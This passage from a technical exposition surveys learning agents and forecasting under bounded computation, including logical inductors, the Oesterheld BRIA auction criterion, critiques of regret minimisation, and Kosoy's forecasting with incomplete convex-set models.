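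Garrabrant gives a numerical example of the same effect. The agent again takes a $5 or a $10 bill, but it also receives $100 times the market's probability that it will take the $5 bill. The table assumes that the agent explores 1% of the time.

| What the agent usually does | Market's probability of "takes the five" | Total if it takes the five | Total if it takes the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the five | 99% | $104 | $109 |
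| Takes the ten | 1% | $6 | $11 |

The market has no information about which days are trials, so the probability is the same whichever bill the agent takes. The ten is $5 better in every comparison, so the agent learns to take it, and its average income falls from about $104 to about $11 a day. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when a predictor has already set the payoffs based on a forecast of the choice.

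The prisoner's dilemma has a similar structure. Two players both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but whatever one player does, the other gains by defecting. Suppose the agent plays against a similar agent that tries to imitate it, and both start out cooperating. When the agent defects at random, the opponent can't foresee it and still cooperates, so the agent gains and learns to defect. The opponent then predicts more and more defection and learns to defect too.

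These examples raise doubts about regret as a goal. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a problem in which the agent takes the first of two actions with probability p. The first action pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second always pays p/4 more. The agent's expected reward is

1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4,

and its regret relative to the better action is p²/4. An agent that always takes the first action gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25. An agent that never takes it gets 0.25 and has no regret, so minimising regret here minimises the reward.

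If both actions pay 1/4 + p/2, every policy has zero regret, but an agent that always takes the first action earns three times as much as one that never takes it. Regret leaves out the effect of the agent's policy on the payoffs, just as it leaves out the effect of the large investors' purchases on prices.

Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can almost always randomise in practice, but they object to a theory of rational choice that depends on randomisation, since some agents might have no independent source of randomness.

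### Acting on a secret

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if the predictor foresees every trial. Each day, a random bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows the bit. A much more powerful predictor doesn't, but it can work out what the agent would do in either case. The agent takes a $5 or a $10 bill as before. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives $100 times the probability the predictor assigns to the agent having taken the $5 bill if the bit had been 0.

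An agent that takes the five when the bit is 0 and the ten when it is 1 receives $5 on half the days and $110 on the other half, for an average of $57.50. An agent that always takes the ten averages $10. But when the bit is 0, taking the five earns $5 less than taking the ten and brings no bonus that day. When the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if the bit were 0, which its present action can't change. The expected-reward agent therefore learns to take the ten almost every day.

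Before learning the bit, the agent would have gained by committing to take the five whenever the bit is 0. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate such commitments with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice pays p² dollars. If she shows every low card, she pays nothing for those, but Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she pays $1 for each high card and 50 cents on average. If she hides the low cards too, Bob can't tell when she has a high one, so he says 50% and she pays 25 cents each time.

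Updateless decision theory recommends doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to. A Bayesian agent can apply this by returning to its original probabilities, which already cover every possible observation. Garrabrant notes that a logical inductor has no comparable starting point. Its early prices reflect ignorance of simple facts as well as of the bit, and may even be arbitrary. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent smaller than its environment must be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self can't have planned for all of them.

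### Trader order as preference

One reply to the five-and-ten problem is that the agent has done nothing wrong. On this view, the order in which LIA lists its traders helps define the agent's preferences. If the most influential trader keeps the agent from taking the ten, then the agent prefers the five, and it is a mistake to describe its goal as valuing the ten more. Someone who wants an agent with different preferences can reorder the traders.

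A related essay, *a case for llms as self predictors*, treats a person's drive to win an Olympic medal as a bias towards the belief "I will win", strong enough that beliefs about diet and exercise adapt to it. It suggests that traders' unequal budgets could represent such biases, but describes this account as not yet fully satisfying.

The reply is right that the criterion does not fix the order of the traders, and that this order can determine what the agent does. It responds to the obvious objection by arguing that preferences are only a concept for predicting actions, so the agent prefers whatever it regularly chooses.

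But the reply does poorly by this standard. In the Kelly market with two traders, the estimate for the ten was $1.16. Suppose that one day the smaller bill is a $1 bill, and the market's prices reflect this. The agent takes the ten and gets $10, and the estimate for the ten rises to $8.31. The next day the agent again chooses between five and ten, and this time it takes the ten. We would expect this change if the agent had held a mistaken belief about the ten, but would have no reason to expect it if the agent had preferred five to ten. Garrabrant's exploring agent also ends up taking the ten almost all the time, whatever the order of the traders.

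Reordering the traders can solve the problem in one case, but someone has to know which trader is right. A more general approach gives the most weight to a trader who bets that every untried action pays the maximum. The agent would then take the ten at once, and the bet would settle. A similar method in bandit theory, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, explores without random trials. But the agent would try every bad action at least once, including any that cause permanent harm, and the optimistic trader would lose influence each time. Oesterheld and colleagues also use high promised payoffs to decide what the agent tries, but they replace the market with an auction in which hypotheses bid to choose the action.

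## Agents that test hypotheses by auction

If an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill always takes the five, it never learns what the ten pays, because bets about the ten settle only if the agent takes it. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this problem by having hypotheses compete in an auction to choose the agent's action. Each hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward for it. A hypothesis that recommends the ten and promises $10 outbids one that recommends the five and promises $5, so the agent takes the ten and receives the promised $10.

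Other hypotheses may predict rewards that the agent never receives, so the theory needs a rule for when an agent may stop believing a hypothesis. An agent that satisfies the rule is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

### Promises, tests and records

In each round, the agent faces a finite set of options, chooses one, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. As under bandit feedback, it doesn't see the rewards it would have received from the other options. The theory doesn't define those rewards. The agent's choices may affect which options it faces later, but it aims only for a high reward in the current round.

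The agent makes a choice and estimates the reward it will receive. A hypothesis likewise gives a recommendation and a promise, which is a number between 0 and 1. The list of hypotheses might contain all programs that run within a certain time limit.

A BRIA must not overestimate. This means that the average

[(estimate₁ − reward₁) + … + (estimate_T − reward_T)] / T

eventually stays below every positive number, however small.

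A BRIA must also cover every hypothesis on the list. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. To justify repeated rejections, it needs a test set of rounds in which it took the option the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's record is the sum of (reward − promise) over these rounds. A hypothesis is covered if the agent rejects it only finitely often, or if its record falls toward minus infinity over the rounds of rejection. An agent that keeps rejecting a hypothesis must therefore keep testing it.

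Each condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 1 never rejects a hypothesis but usually overestimates, while one that always estimates 0 never overestimates but rejects even the most reliable hypotheses.

### A digit of π or a sure payment

Suppose in round t one option pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays a known amount xₜ between 0 and 1. Standard Bayesian decision theory assumes the agent can do any calculation, so it covers only agents that can compute the digit. An agent that can't do this in time should value the digit at about 0.5, and so should take the digit when xₜ is below 0.5 and the known amount when xₜ is above 0.5.

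The ban on overestimating is not enough to produce this policy, because an agent could obey it while always taking the digit and alternating between estimates of 0 and 1. Suppose, however, that the list contains a hypothesis that always recommends the payment and promises xₜ. The payment always equals the promise, so the hypothesis's record is zero on any test set. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and from some round on, its estimates are at least xₜ.

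Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, about half of those it tests are 1s, so the record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either. With further hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, the estimates must approach or exceed the larger of 0.5 and xₜ. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must be at least as high.

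If xₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.8, the agent must therefore average at least 0.65 in the long run. Always taking the payment yields 0.55, and always taking the digit yields 0.5. Only the sensible policy reaches 0.65, so the agent has to follow it in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

Biased tests can mislead an agent that uses the simpler rule of following whichever hypothesis has the higher average reward in its tests. Suppose the agent can take 0.2 or 0.4 on odd days and 0.6 or 0.9 on even days. One hypothesis always recommends the larger amount, and another does so only on odd days. If the agent tests the better hypothesis only on odd days and the worse one only on even days, their averages are 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent follows the worse one. Promises prevent this, because on even days the better hypothesis can promise 0.9 and deliver it, while the worse one can deliver only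 0.6.

Oesterheld and colleagues note that every deterministic schedule of tests is biased in some environment. Choosing at random which hypothesis to test would remove the bias, as in a randomised medical trial, but this requires randomness that is independent of the environment.

### The auction

The proof that BRIAs exist constructs one. Each hypothesis has some wealth, in the same units as the rewards, and every round has four steps.

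1. Each hypothesis bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance. The ith hypothesis might get 1/(n × i²) in round n.

In the following example, the agent chooses between a digit of π and a sure payment of 0.6. The first hypothesis recommends the payment and promises 0.6. The second recommends the digit and promises 1. Both start with a wealth of 1, and the first round's digit is 0.

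| Round | Payment hypothesis: wealth | Bid | Digit hypothesis: wealth | Bid | Option taken | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | Digit | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Payment | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.375 | Payment | 0.6 |

After losing in the first round, the digit hypothesis is left with only its allowance of 0.25. By round 7 its wealth has grown to 0.61, and it wins again. If the digit is another 0, its next win comes in round 73, and if that digit is also 0, the following win comes in about round 800. When a digit is a 1, the hypothesis makes a profit and may win several rounds in a row. But a digit is worth only 0.5 on average, so winning against bids of 0.6 loses money over time.

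Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to an unlimited total over time, so that the agent never gives up on it permanently. The average amount handed out per round must also go to zero, because hypotheses can spend it on bad choices.

Adding up the hypotheses' wealth shows that the agent does not overestimate. Whenever the winning bid is higher than the reward, the winner loses the difference. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth, so if all hypotheses start with nothing, the agent's total overestimation never exceeds the total allowance. With allowances of 1/(n × i²), this is at most 16.1 after 10,000 rounds, or an average of 0.0016 a round.

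Coverage follows from a similar argument. The agent rejects a hypothesis only when the hypothesis has too little money to bid what it promised. The hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so if the agent keeps rejecting it, its total losses in tests must also grow without limit.

### How long a good hypothesis waits

Suppose an established hypothesis reliably earns 0.4 a round and bids 0.4. Another hypothesis could earn 0.9 a round, but it starts with nothing and must save more than 0.4 before the agent tries it. The table shows how many rounds of allowance it needs, depending on its place on the list. The last column uses a larger allowance that also meets both requirements.

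| Place on the list | Allowance 1/(n × i²) | Allowance 1/(√n × i²) |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 21 | 6 |
| 10th | about 10¹⁷ | about 430 |
| 100th | about 10^1,737 | about 4 million |

The larger allowance also gives more money to bad hypotheses, which raises the limit on average overestimation after 10,000 rounds from 0.0016 to 0.033. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld says that the speed of learning depends on both how soon the right hypothesis gets money and how much the agent spends on testing others. The criterion doesn't require any particular rate of learning. The list may contain all programs that run within a time limit, so most useful ones are much further down than 100th place.

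### Running time

The theorem on computability applies to any list of hypotheses that a program can generate, if each hypothesis runs in time at most proportional to some function g(t) that grows at least as fast as log t. The agent can then run in time proportional to g(t) × q(t), where q may be almost any function that goes to infinity, however slowly. If the hypotheses run in time proportional to t², for example, the agent can run in time proportional to t² log log t. It does this by admitting new hypotheses very gradually, so the slower q grows, the longer it takes to admit good ones.

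The extra factor is unavoidable if the list contains all programs that run in time proportional to g(t). If a BRIA for this list also ran in such a time, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in each round, recommend a different option, and promise 1. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it would never test the hypothesis. The argument assumes that the agent has at least two options and an estimate below 1 in infinitely many rounds.

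LIA is far slower because it has to search for prices, while the auction only has to find the highest bid.

Testing a hypothesis can do more harm in an auction than in a market, however. A logical inductor can give an unproven trader a tiny budget, so that the trader's bets reveal its quality while hardly moving the price. An agent that uses an auction can test a hypothesis only by doing what it recommends, even if that is a disaster. Oesterheld tells Filan that if a BRIA had to choose a price for a fair coin toss every day, it would choose each available price infinitely often. It would choose one price on all but a vanishing fraction of days, but the price would not converge.

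Hypotheses can specialise, like traders and unlike ordinary experts. A hypothesis that is good at only one rare kind of decision can bid only when that kind comes up and promise zero otherwise.

### Guaranteed and random payoffs

Suppose that in each round t an efficient program can identify an option and a lower bound Lₜ on its reward. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA's average reward is then, in the limit, at least the average of the Lₜ. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises Lₜ. Following this hypothesis always yields at least the promised reward, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. So if the agent can always decline a bet and keep its money, no series of bets can make it lose money on average in the long run.

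The condition concerns only what happens when the agent takes the option, so the theorem also applies when someone predicts the agent's choices. In an earlier example, the agent takes a $5 or a $10 bill and also receives $100 times the predicted probability that it takes the five. If the predictor foresees each choice, taking the five always brings $105 and taking the ten always brings $10. With these amounts rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a BRIA learns to take the five. The exploring agent with a logical inductor, whose exploratory choices the market could not predict, learned to take the ten.

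In such cases, BRIAs generally agree with evidential decision theory, which rates an action by its expected reward given that the agent takes it. If the predictor knows only how often the agent takes each bill, neither choice guarantees $105, so the theorem doesn't determine which one the agent makes.

A similar theorem covers options whose payoffs look random. It makes precise the requirement, in the example with π, that the tests be uncorrelated with the digits. Suppose an efficient program computes a mean μₜ for one option in each round. Suppose also that no selection rule running within the agent's own time limit can pick out infinitely many rounds, among those where the agent takes that option, in which the average reward differs in the limit from the average μₜ. Then a BRIA's long-run average reward is at least the average of the μₜ.

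The agent's time limit matters here because the agent chooses the tests. In the corresponding theorem for logical inductors, the weightings could depend on prices for a similar reason.

Another version of the theorem defines randomness through betting. Suppose an option pays 0 or 1, and the BRIA's average reward kept falling clearly below 0.5. A gambler could then bet a small fixed fraction of their money on a 0 whenever the agent tests the hypothesis that this option is worth slightly less than 0.5. The agent can keep rejecting that hypothesis only if the option pays less than promised in those tests, so the gambler's wealth would grow without bound. If no gambler within the agent's time limit can do this, the average reward must be at least 0.5 in the limit.

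### Two BRIAs in a game

When two BRIAs play each other, neither has a guaranteed reward from most actions. For example, in one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who always defects gets at least 0.2, and no fixed action guarantees more. By the theorem on guaranteed payoffs, each BRIA must average at least 0.2 in the long run.

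Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem. If a pattern of joint play gives both players more than they can guarantee with a single fixed action, then for any lists of hypotheses, some pair of BRIAs plays with frequencies arbitrarily close to that pattern. The players can cooperate almost all the time, defect in 99% of rounds for an average of 0.204, or divide the gains so unequally that one gets 0.3 and the other 0.8.

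The proof uses coordinated tests. To sustain cooperation in the example, both players could cooperate in 90% of rounds and estimate 0.5 in every round. In the remaining rounds, one player tests an action while the other defects. Testing "defect and get 1" then always earns 0.2, and testing "cooperate and get 0.6" always earns nothing, so the records of both hypotheses fall without limit. Each player averages at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so neither overestimates.

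These agents care only about the current reward, and they cooperate because their tests never find a profitable defection. This differs from the folk theorem for repeated games, where players cooperate to avoid losses in later rounds.

The construction assumes a lot of coordination between the agents, and ordinary auctions may not produce it. Two identical auctions would learn to cooperate, because whenever a hypothesis that recommends defection wins in one, its copy wins in the other, and both agents get 0.2. But if hypotheses can base their recommendations on something that differs between the agents, such as random noise, a hypothesis can sometimes defect against a cooperator and get 1. Oesterheld tells Filan that different versions of the paper reached different results, including convergence to Nash equilibrium under some assumptions. In his experiments, the agents generally learned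 to defect, though their hypotheses were simple and not designed to coordinate.

### The case against regret

Oesterheld and colleagues also use a decision problem called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. A safe option pays 0.5, and a risky option pays 1 if the agent's program takes the safe option on this problem and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew all the payoffs and took the best option would contradict itself. If it takes the safe option, the risky one pays 1 and is better. If it takes the risky option, it gets 0, and the safe one is better.

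A BRIA learns to take the safe option in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. The hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct, whereas the risky option gives no reward whenever the agent takes it.

No deterministic agent can have low regret here, because in every round the option it didn't take would have given 0.5 more reward. Regret normally compares the agent with one fixed option over all rounds, and the table uses this comparison for three agents.

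| How often the agent takes the safe option | Its average reward | "Always safe" | "Always risky" | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half the time | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

No deterministic agent can get its long-run average regret below 0.25. The agent that reaches this minimum earns half as much as one that always chooses the safe option.

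Randomising changes the problem if the predictor can run the agent's program but can't foresee its random draws. The bandit algorithm Exp4 then achieves no-regret. Suppose the agent takes the safe option with probability p and the predictor's simulation uses its own random draws. The risky option then pays p on average, and the agent's expected reward is

p/2 + (1 − p)p.

The agent has no regret only if both options pay the same, which requires p = 0.5 and gives an expected reward of 0.5. That is no more than a BRIA gets by always playing safe. An agent with p = 0.75 would earn 0.5625, but it would have a regret of 0.1875, because always taking the risky option would seem to pay 0.75.

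In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld mainly objects that regret is a standard for the actions an agent takes, but not for the probabilities with which it takes them. An agent may need to randomise to have low regret, but it can meet the standard without choosing good probabilities. The earlier version of Newcomb's problem, where minimising regret also minimises reward, is a more extreme case. In that problem, a deterministic BRIA learns to take the first action, which gives it the highest reward.

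Oesterheld considers this important for game theory, where players try to predict and respond to one another. Researchers sometimes justify equilibrium play by showing that no-regret learners reach some form of equilibrium if they converge. He replies that the definition of regret already contains much of this conclusion, because regret measures how much more a different action would have earned with the other players' behaviour held fixed.

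### The case for regret

Oesterheld nevertheless calls regret minimisation "a compelling criterion", and the objections to it mostly concern environments that respond to predictions of the agent. The weather, by contrast, does not change because someone forecasts it or takes an umbrella. In an environment like this, regret correctly measures how much better a fixed policy would have done.

A BRIA can even miss a good option in an environment that never reacts to it. Suppose the payoffs are fixed in advance, and the risky option happens to pay 0 in exactly the rounds when the auction tests it and 1 in all the others. A BRIA takes the safe 0.5, although always taking the risky option would have earned nearly 1. It observes the same rewards as in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, where no deterministic agent could have earned more than 0.5. The disagreement about regret is therefore partly about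 whether untaken options have definite rewards. A learner that tests at random would discover the good option here, since the fixed payoffs can't depend on its draws.

The assumption of independent randomness is also mild for computers. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that, to predict the agent's choices, an adversary would need to know the exact state of its random number generator and of any video or hardware noise it uses. They prefer to do without the assumption, which is reasonable for a general theory, but someone building a learner for an environment without powerful predictors has little reason to give up the bounds that randomness allows.

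Those bounds have the considerable advantage of applying after a definite number of rounds. The BRIA criterion guarantees nothing by any particular round, and with the standard allowance the auction may take longer than the age of the universe to try the tenth hypothesis. No-regret learning also gives a more precise prediction in the prisoner's dilemma. It leads to defection, while the folk theorem allows anything from near-total cooperation to near-total defection.

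A BRIA is also limited because it considers only the current reward. If a blue box gives a high reward today but lowers the rewards for the next 1,000 days, the agent still takes it. Ordinary regret has the same limitation because it treats the later rewards as fixed. Planning over many steps requires a different standard of comparison.

Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that a logical inductor could be used to construct a BRIA if the agent explores randomly or pseudorandomly. The agent could then use the market's expected rewards as its estimates. Logical inductors learn to give related claims consistent probabilities, so this construction might also make the agent's estimates consistent from one decision to another. The BRIA criterion does not require such consistency, and the paper leaves open whether a modified criterion could.

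## Forecasting when a hypothesis describes only part of the data

In the auction, a hypothesis can specialise by promising nothing on decisions it isn't suited to. A hypothesis in Bayesian forecasting can't do this because it must give a probability to every possible observation, including those nobody can predict. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) adapts the logical induction market to sequences of observations and lets a hypothesis describe some features of the data while leaving the rest open.

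### A sequence with one simple rule

In a sequence such as 00 11 11 00 11 …, each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) remark in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that any child would soon predict the even-numbered bits correctly.

A Bayesian forecaster may fail to use a correct rule that covers only part of the data. Suppose it gives equal weight to two complete models. Under model A, the odd bits are fair coin tosses and the even bits copy them. Under model B, every bit is 1 with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If nine of the first ten pairs are 11 and one is 00, model A gives the data a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.0010, and model B gives them 0.81⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0015. Every further ten pairs in the same proportions multiply the odds in favour of B by about 1.54. After 200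 pairs, the odds are more than 5,000 to 1, and the forecaster follows B almost completely. When an odd bit is 0, it then gives the next bit only about a 10% chance of being 0, although every even bit so far has matched the odd bit before it. The forecaster has abandoned model A's copying rule because model A gave the odd bits a lower probability than B did.

A third model that combined B's predictions for the odd bits with A's rule would solve the problem here. Any model Q can be corrected in the same way, giving a version that predicts the odd bits as Q does and always copies them. If Q keeps giving the copies a probability of 90% or less, the corrected version's advantage over Q grows without limit. But a mixture over all computable models contains infinitely many other models, and if no program generates the odd bits, new ones may keep gaining the most weight.

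Solomonoff's theory of prediction uses such a mixture, the universal semimeasure M. Because some programs stop producing output, M's probabilities for the next bit being 0 or 1 can add up to less than 1. Lattimore and colleagues prove that for some sequences with copied bits, M's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1. But rescaling the two probabilities to add up to 1 lets the mixture learn the even bits, along with any other pattern that a program can compute.

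The proof relies on a theorem that its discoverers had not published. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives a different proof that also bounds the errors. If a k-bit program decides which strings fit the pattern, the squared errors on the bits it fixes add up to at most a constant times k⁴ × 4ᵏ. If a k-bit program computes the whole sequence, the unsquared errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. For k = 20, the bounds are about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 14, ignoring the constants. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether the exponential bound can be improved. They also show that for some patterns the unsquared errors have an unbounded sum, although it may grow very slowly.

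Patterns that describe only part of the data are common in practice. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of a program that learns to tell black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is fairly simple, but a realistic probability distribution over films would be extremely complex, and it isn't clear what "realistic" would mean.

### Incomplete models as convex sets

An incomplete model is a convex set M of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. Convex means that if μ and ν belong to M, so does every mixture aμ + (1 − a)ν with a between 0 and 1. An environment satisfies the model if its true distribution belongs to M.

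For the copied bits, the model is

M = { μ : for every n, μ gives probability 1 to "bit 2n equals bit 2n − 1" }.

This set contains model A, its variants with biased coins, and every other distribution that obeys the rule, including those no program can compute. The set is convex because mixing two distributions amounts to tossing a coin at the start to decide which one generates the data, so if both obey the rule, the mixture does too.

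A complete model is a set containing one distribution, and the set of all distributions expresses total ignorance. Models between these can restrict the probabilities of an observation without fixing them. In Kosoy's example, an observation can be 0, 1 or 2, each with probability at least 0.1. This describes any process seen through a sensor that outputs a uniformly random value 30% of the time. The model assigns no probabilities to the distributions in its set, so an opponent may choose the true one.

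The model has to be updated as observations come in. When each observation has finitely many possible values, this means taking every distribution in M that gave the past observations positive probability, conditioning it on those observations, and then adding the limits of the resulting distributions. Let Mₙ be the updated set after n observations. If the nth observation was an odd-numbered bit with value 1, every distribution in Mₙ assigns probability 1 to the next bit being 1.

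### Gamblers who know one rule

In each round, Kosoy's forecaster announces a probability distribution F over the whole infinite sequence, consistent with the observations so far. A gambler chooses a payoff f(x) that depends continuously on the sequence x and on the forecast, and pays its expected value under the forecast. The gambler's gain is

f(x) − (expected value of f under F).

Suppose F gives the next even bit a 70% chance of copying the last bit. A gambler who relies on the rule pays 70 cents for a share that pays $1 if the bit is copied, and is certain to make 30 cents if the rule holds. With the noisy sensor, if the forecast gives the value 0 a probability of 2%, a share in that value costs 2 cents and has an expected value of at least 10 cents under every distribution in the model, but it may still pay nothing.

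Such a bet exists whenever the forecast is some distance from the model. In the plane, one can draw a straight line between a convex region and any point at a distance from it. The Hahn–Banach theorem extends this to the space of probability distributions, where the dividing line corresponds to a payoff whose expected value is higher under every member of the model than under the forecast. The model must be convex for this to work. If a model allowed a bit to have probability 0.2 or 0.8 but nothing in between, a forecast of 0.5 would violate it, but any bet on the bit that gained under one of the permitted probabilities would lose under the other.

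Kosoy assigns each model a series of gamblers with tolerances ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If the forecast is a distance r > ε from Mₙ, the gambler's payoff is at most r − ε in size, and its expected gain is at least (r − ε)r/2. With ε = 0.1 and r = 0.5, for example, the payoff is at most 0.4 in size and the expected gain is at least 0.1. The bet shrinks continuously to zero as r falls to ε, as the fixed-point argument requires, and the gambler does not bet at smaller distances.

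Bets about the distant future stay open for a long time, so each gambler bets only while the total value of its earlier bets is uncertain by at most $1. If the environment satisfies the model, the gambler's losses are limited with probability 1, and if its bets add up to an infinite amount, its gains do too.

The forecaster prevents this by combining all the gamblers, much as LIA combines traders. The kth gambler has weight 1/k², which is multiplied by 1/b³ for its version with a budget of b dollars. The Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps guarantees that some forecast gives probability 1 to the sequences on which the combined bet pays most. The price of the bet is then its highest possible payoff, so the combined gambler can't gain. Each gambler's gains are therefore limited, its bets add up to a finite amount, and the forecast's distance from the model eventually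 stays below any number larger than ε.

For the copied bits, the limit on gains also bounds the total error, although Kosoy doesn't state this bound. It can be derived by adding a gambler who starts with $1 and, before each even bit, buys one share in the copy for every dollar it has. If the forecast gives the copy probability p, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 2 − p, which is at least 2^(1−p). By the same calculation as for LIA, a gambler who enters in round k as the kth on the list can gain at most about 22k² dollars. The errors 1 − p on all later even bits therefore add up to at most about log₂(22k²), or 18 for the hundredth gambler. In Solomonoff's mixture, the corresponding sum can grow without limit for some patterns.

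### What converges, and in what sense

Kosoy's theorem starts with any countable list of incomplete models. It states that a single forecaster exists such that, for every model M on the list and every true distribution in M,

distance(Fₙ, Mₙ) → 0 with probability 1,

where Fₙ is the forecast after n observations. Several models on the list may be true at once, and the forecast then converges to each of them.

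The distance is a version of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. For two distributions μ and ν, it is the largest difference

(expected value of f under μ) − (expected value of f under ν)

over all functions f whose greatest absolute value and steepest slope add up to at most 1. The slope depends on how far apart two sequences are. In the example, they are at distance 1 if they differ in the next bit, and at distance 2⁻ᵐ if they first differ m places after it. A function with limited slope can therefore depend only slightly on remote bits. Two forecasts that are certain of every bit and disagree only about the next one are 0.67 apart. If they disagree only about the bit ten places after it, they are 0.001 apart.

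This scale restarts in every round. If distances were always measured from the first bit of the sequence, any two forecasts that agreed with a long enough history would count as close, and the theorem would be trivial.

For the copied bits, the theorem implies that the probability of a match approaches 1 for the next pair and for the pair any fixed number of places ahead, such as 50. But it doesn't imply that the forecaster comes to expect the rule to hold forever. Suppose that after n bits the forecaster is certain of the rule for the next n pairs and gives every later pair an independent 99% chance of matching. The distance from the model goes to zero because the doubtful pairs are further and further ahead. Yet the forecaster always gives probability 0 to "the rule never fails", while every distribution in the model gives it probability 1.

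Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, so it would reflect this disagreement. In this example it is always 1. A 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins shows that Bayesian forecasters with a true hypothesis converge in total variation, so their forecasts become reliable over periods of every length simultaneously. Kosoy's theorem allows any choice of scale, including one that discounts the future more slowly, but changing the scale may require a different forecaster.

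If the task were only to predict the next observation, the copied bits would be an example of sleeping experts, the online learning term for experts who forecast in some rounds and abstain in others. Kosoy notes that even then, incomplete models are more general than sleeping experts. For example, a model may specify only that the next observation is an odd number, which is a partial forecast rather than an abstention.

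### Comparison with logical induction

The table compares Kosoy's forecaster with a logical inductor.

| | Logical inductor | Kosoy's forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| What it prices | Sentences, with prices that may be inconsistent on any given day | A full probability distribution over sequences of observations |
| Who bets | Every efficient trader | Any countable list of gamblers, computable or not |
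| Feedback | Proofs, which may come late or never | One observation per round |
| Source of the data | A computable list of proved sentences | A random process, which may respond to the forecasts |
| Computability | Computable, but extremely slow | Not shown |
| Rate of convergence | None from the criterion | None from the theorem |

In the copied-bits example, observed bits can enter a logical inductor's database as new axioms, but the theorem that covers this requires an efficient program that lists them, and arbitrary odd bits don't come from such a program. Kosoy's theorem covers arbitrary odd bits, but its proof gives no way to compute the forecasts. Kosoy proves only that a suitable forecast exists and can be chosen in a mathematically well-behaved way, whereas LIA can search for approximately suitable prices.

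### Proved relations as incomplete models

Suppose a logical inductor's database contains "exactly one of φ and ψ is true". The distributions over truth values that respect this relation form a convex set, so the set can serve as an incomplete model. If a share of φ costs 50 cents and a share of ψ costs 30, a trader who buys both gains 20 cents, because exactly one of them pays a dollar. Kosoy's gamblers make the same kind of bet when a forecast violates a model.

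To apply Kosoy's theorem, however, we would have to treat the truth values as observations that arrive one at a time, which would lose much of the value of the proof. Kosoy values a gambler's bets over every continuation of the observed history, including those that violate the relation. The 20-cent profit is therefore secure only once the truth values arrive, whereas in logical induction it is secure as soon as the relation enters the database. We could delete the violating sequences whenever a proof arrived, but that would in effect restore the deductive process.

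A single relation would also not affect the theorem's conclusion, which concerns only the long run. To affect it, the relation would have to hold for infinitely many pairs, as the copying rule does. The forecaster would then learn the relation from examples, as it would learn a regularity that nobody had proved.

### Environments larger than the agent

Bayesian forecasting guarantees success under realizability, the assumption that the true environment is one of the forecaster's hypotheses. Kosoy points out that a forecaster always needs more computation than any of its hypotheses, so realizability can hold only if the environment is simpler than the forecaster. An agent that runs on a computer inside its environment can't meet this condition, because the environment includes that computer and everything else.

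Solomonoff's mixture includes every computable environment, which makes the mixture itself uncomputable. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, note that AIXI, an ideal agent based on this mixture, can't accurately model a game against another AIXI. They explain that a forecaster that predicts with arbitrary programs needs an oracle to detect which ones run forever without producing the next bit. The oracle works only for programs that don't consult it. The forecaster does consult it, so it is not among its own hypotheses. They instead use a reflective oracle, similar to the one in the reconstruction of LIA, so that agents can model others as powerful as themselves.

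With incomplete models, the forecaster doesn't need a hypothesis about the whole environment. If it has a hypothesis about only the even bits of a sequence, it would still learn to predict them when the odd bits depend on their own forecasts, as the rain does in Dawid's example.

The theorem still requires at least one useful model on the list to be exactly true of the environment. If even-numbered bits randomly fail to copy one time in 1,000, the first failure refutes the strict copying rule, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything about that rule. A looser model, in which each even-numbered bit copies with probability at least 99% given the past, is also convex and remains true. If it is on the list, the forecasts converge to giving each copy a probability of at least 99%.

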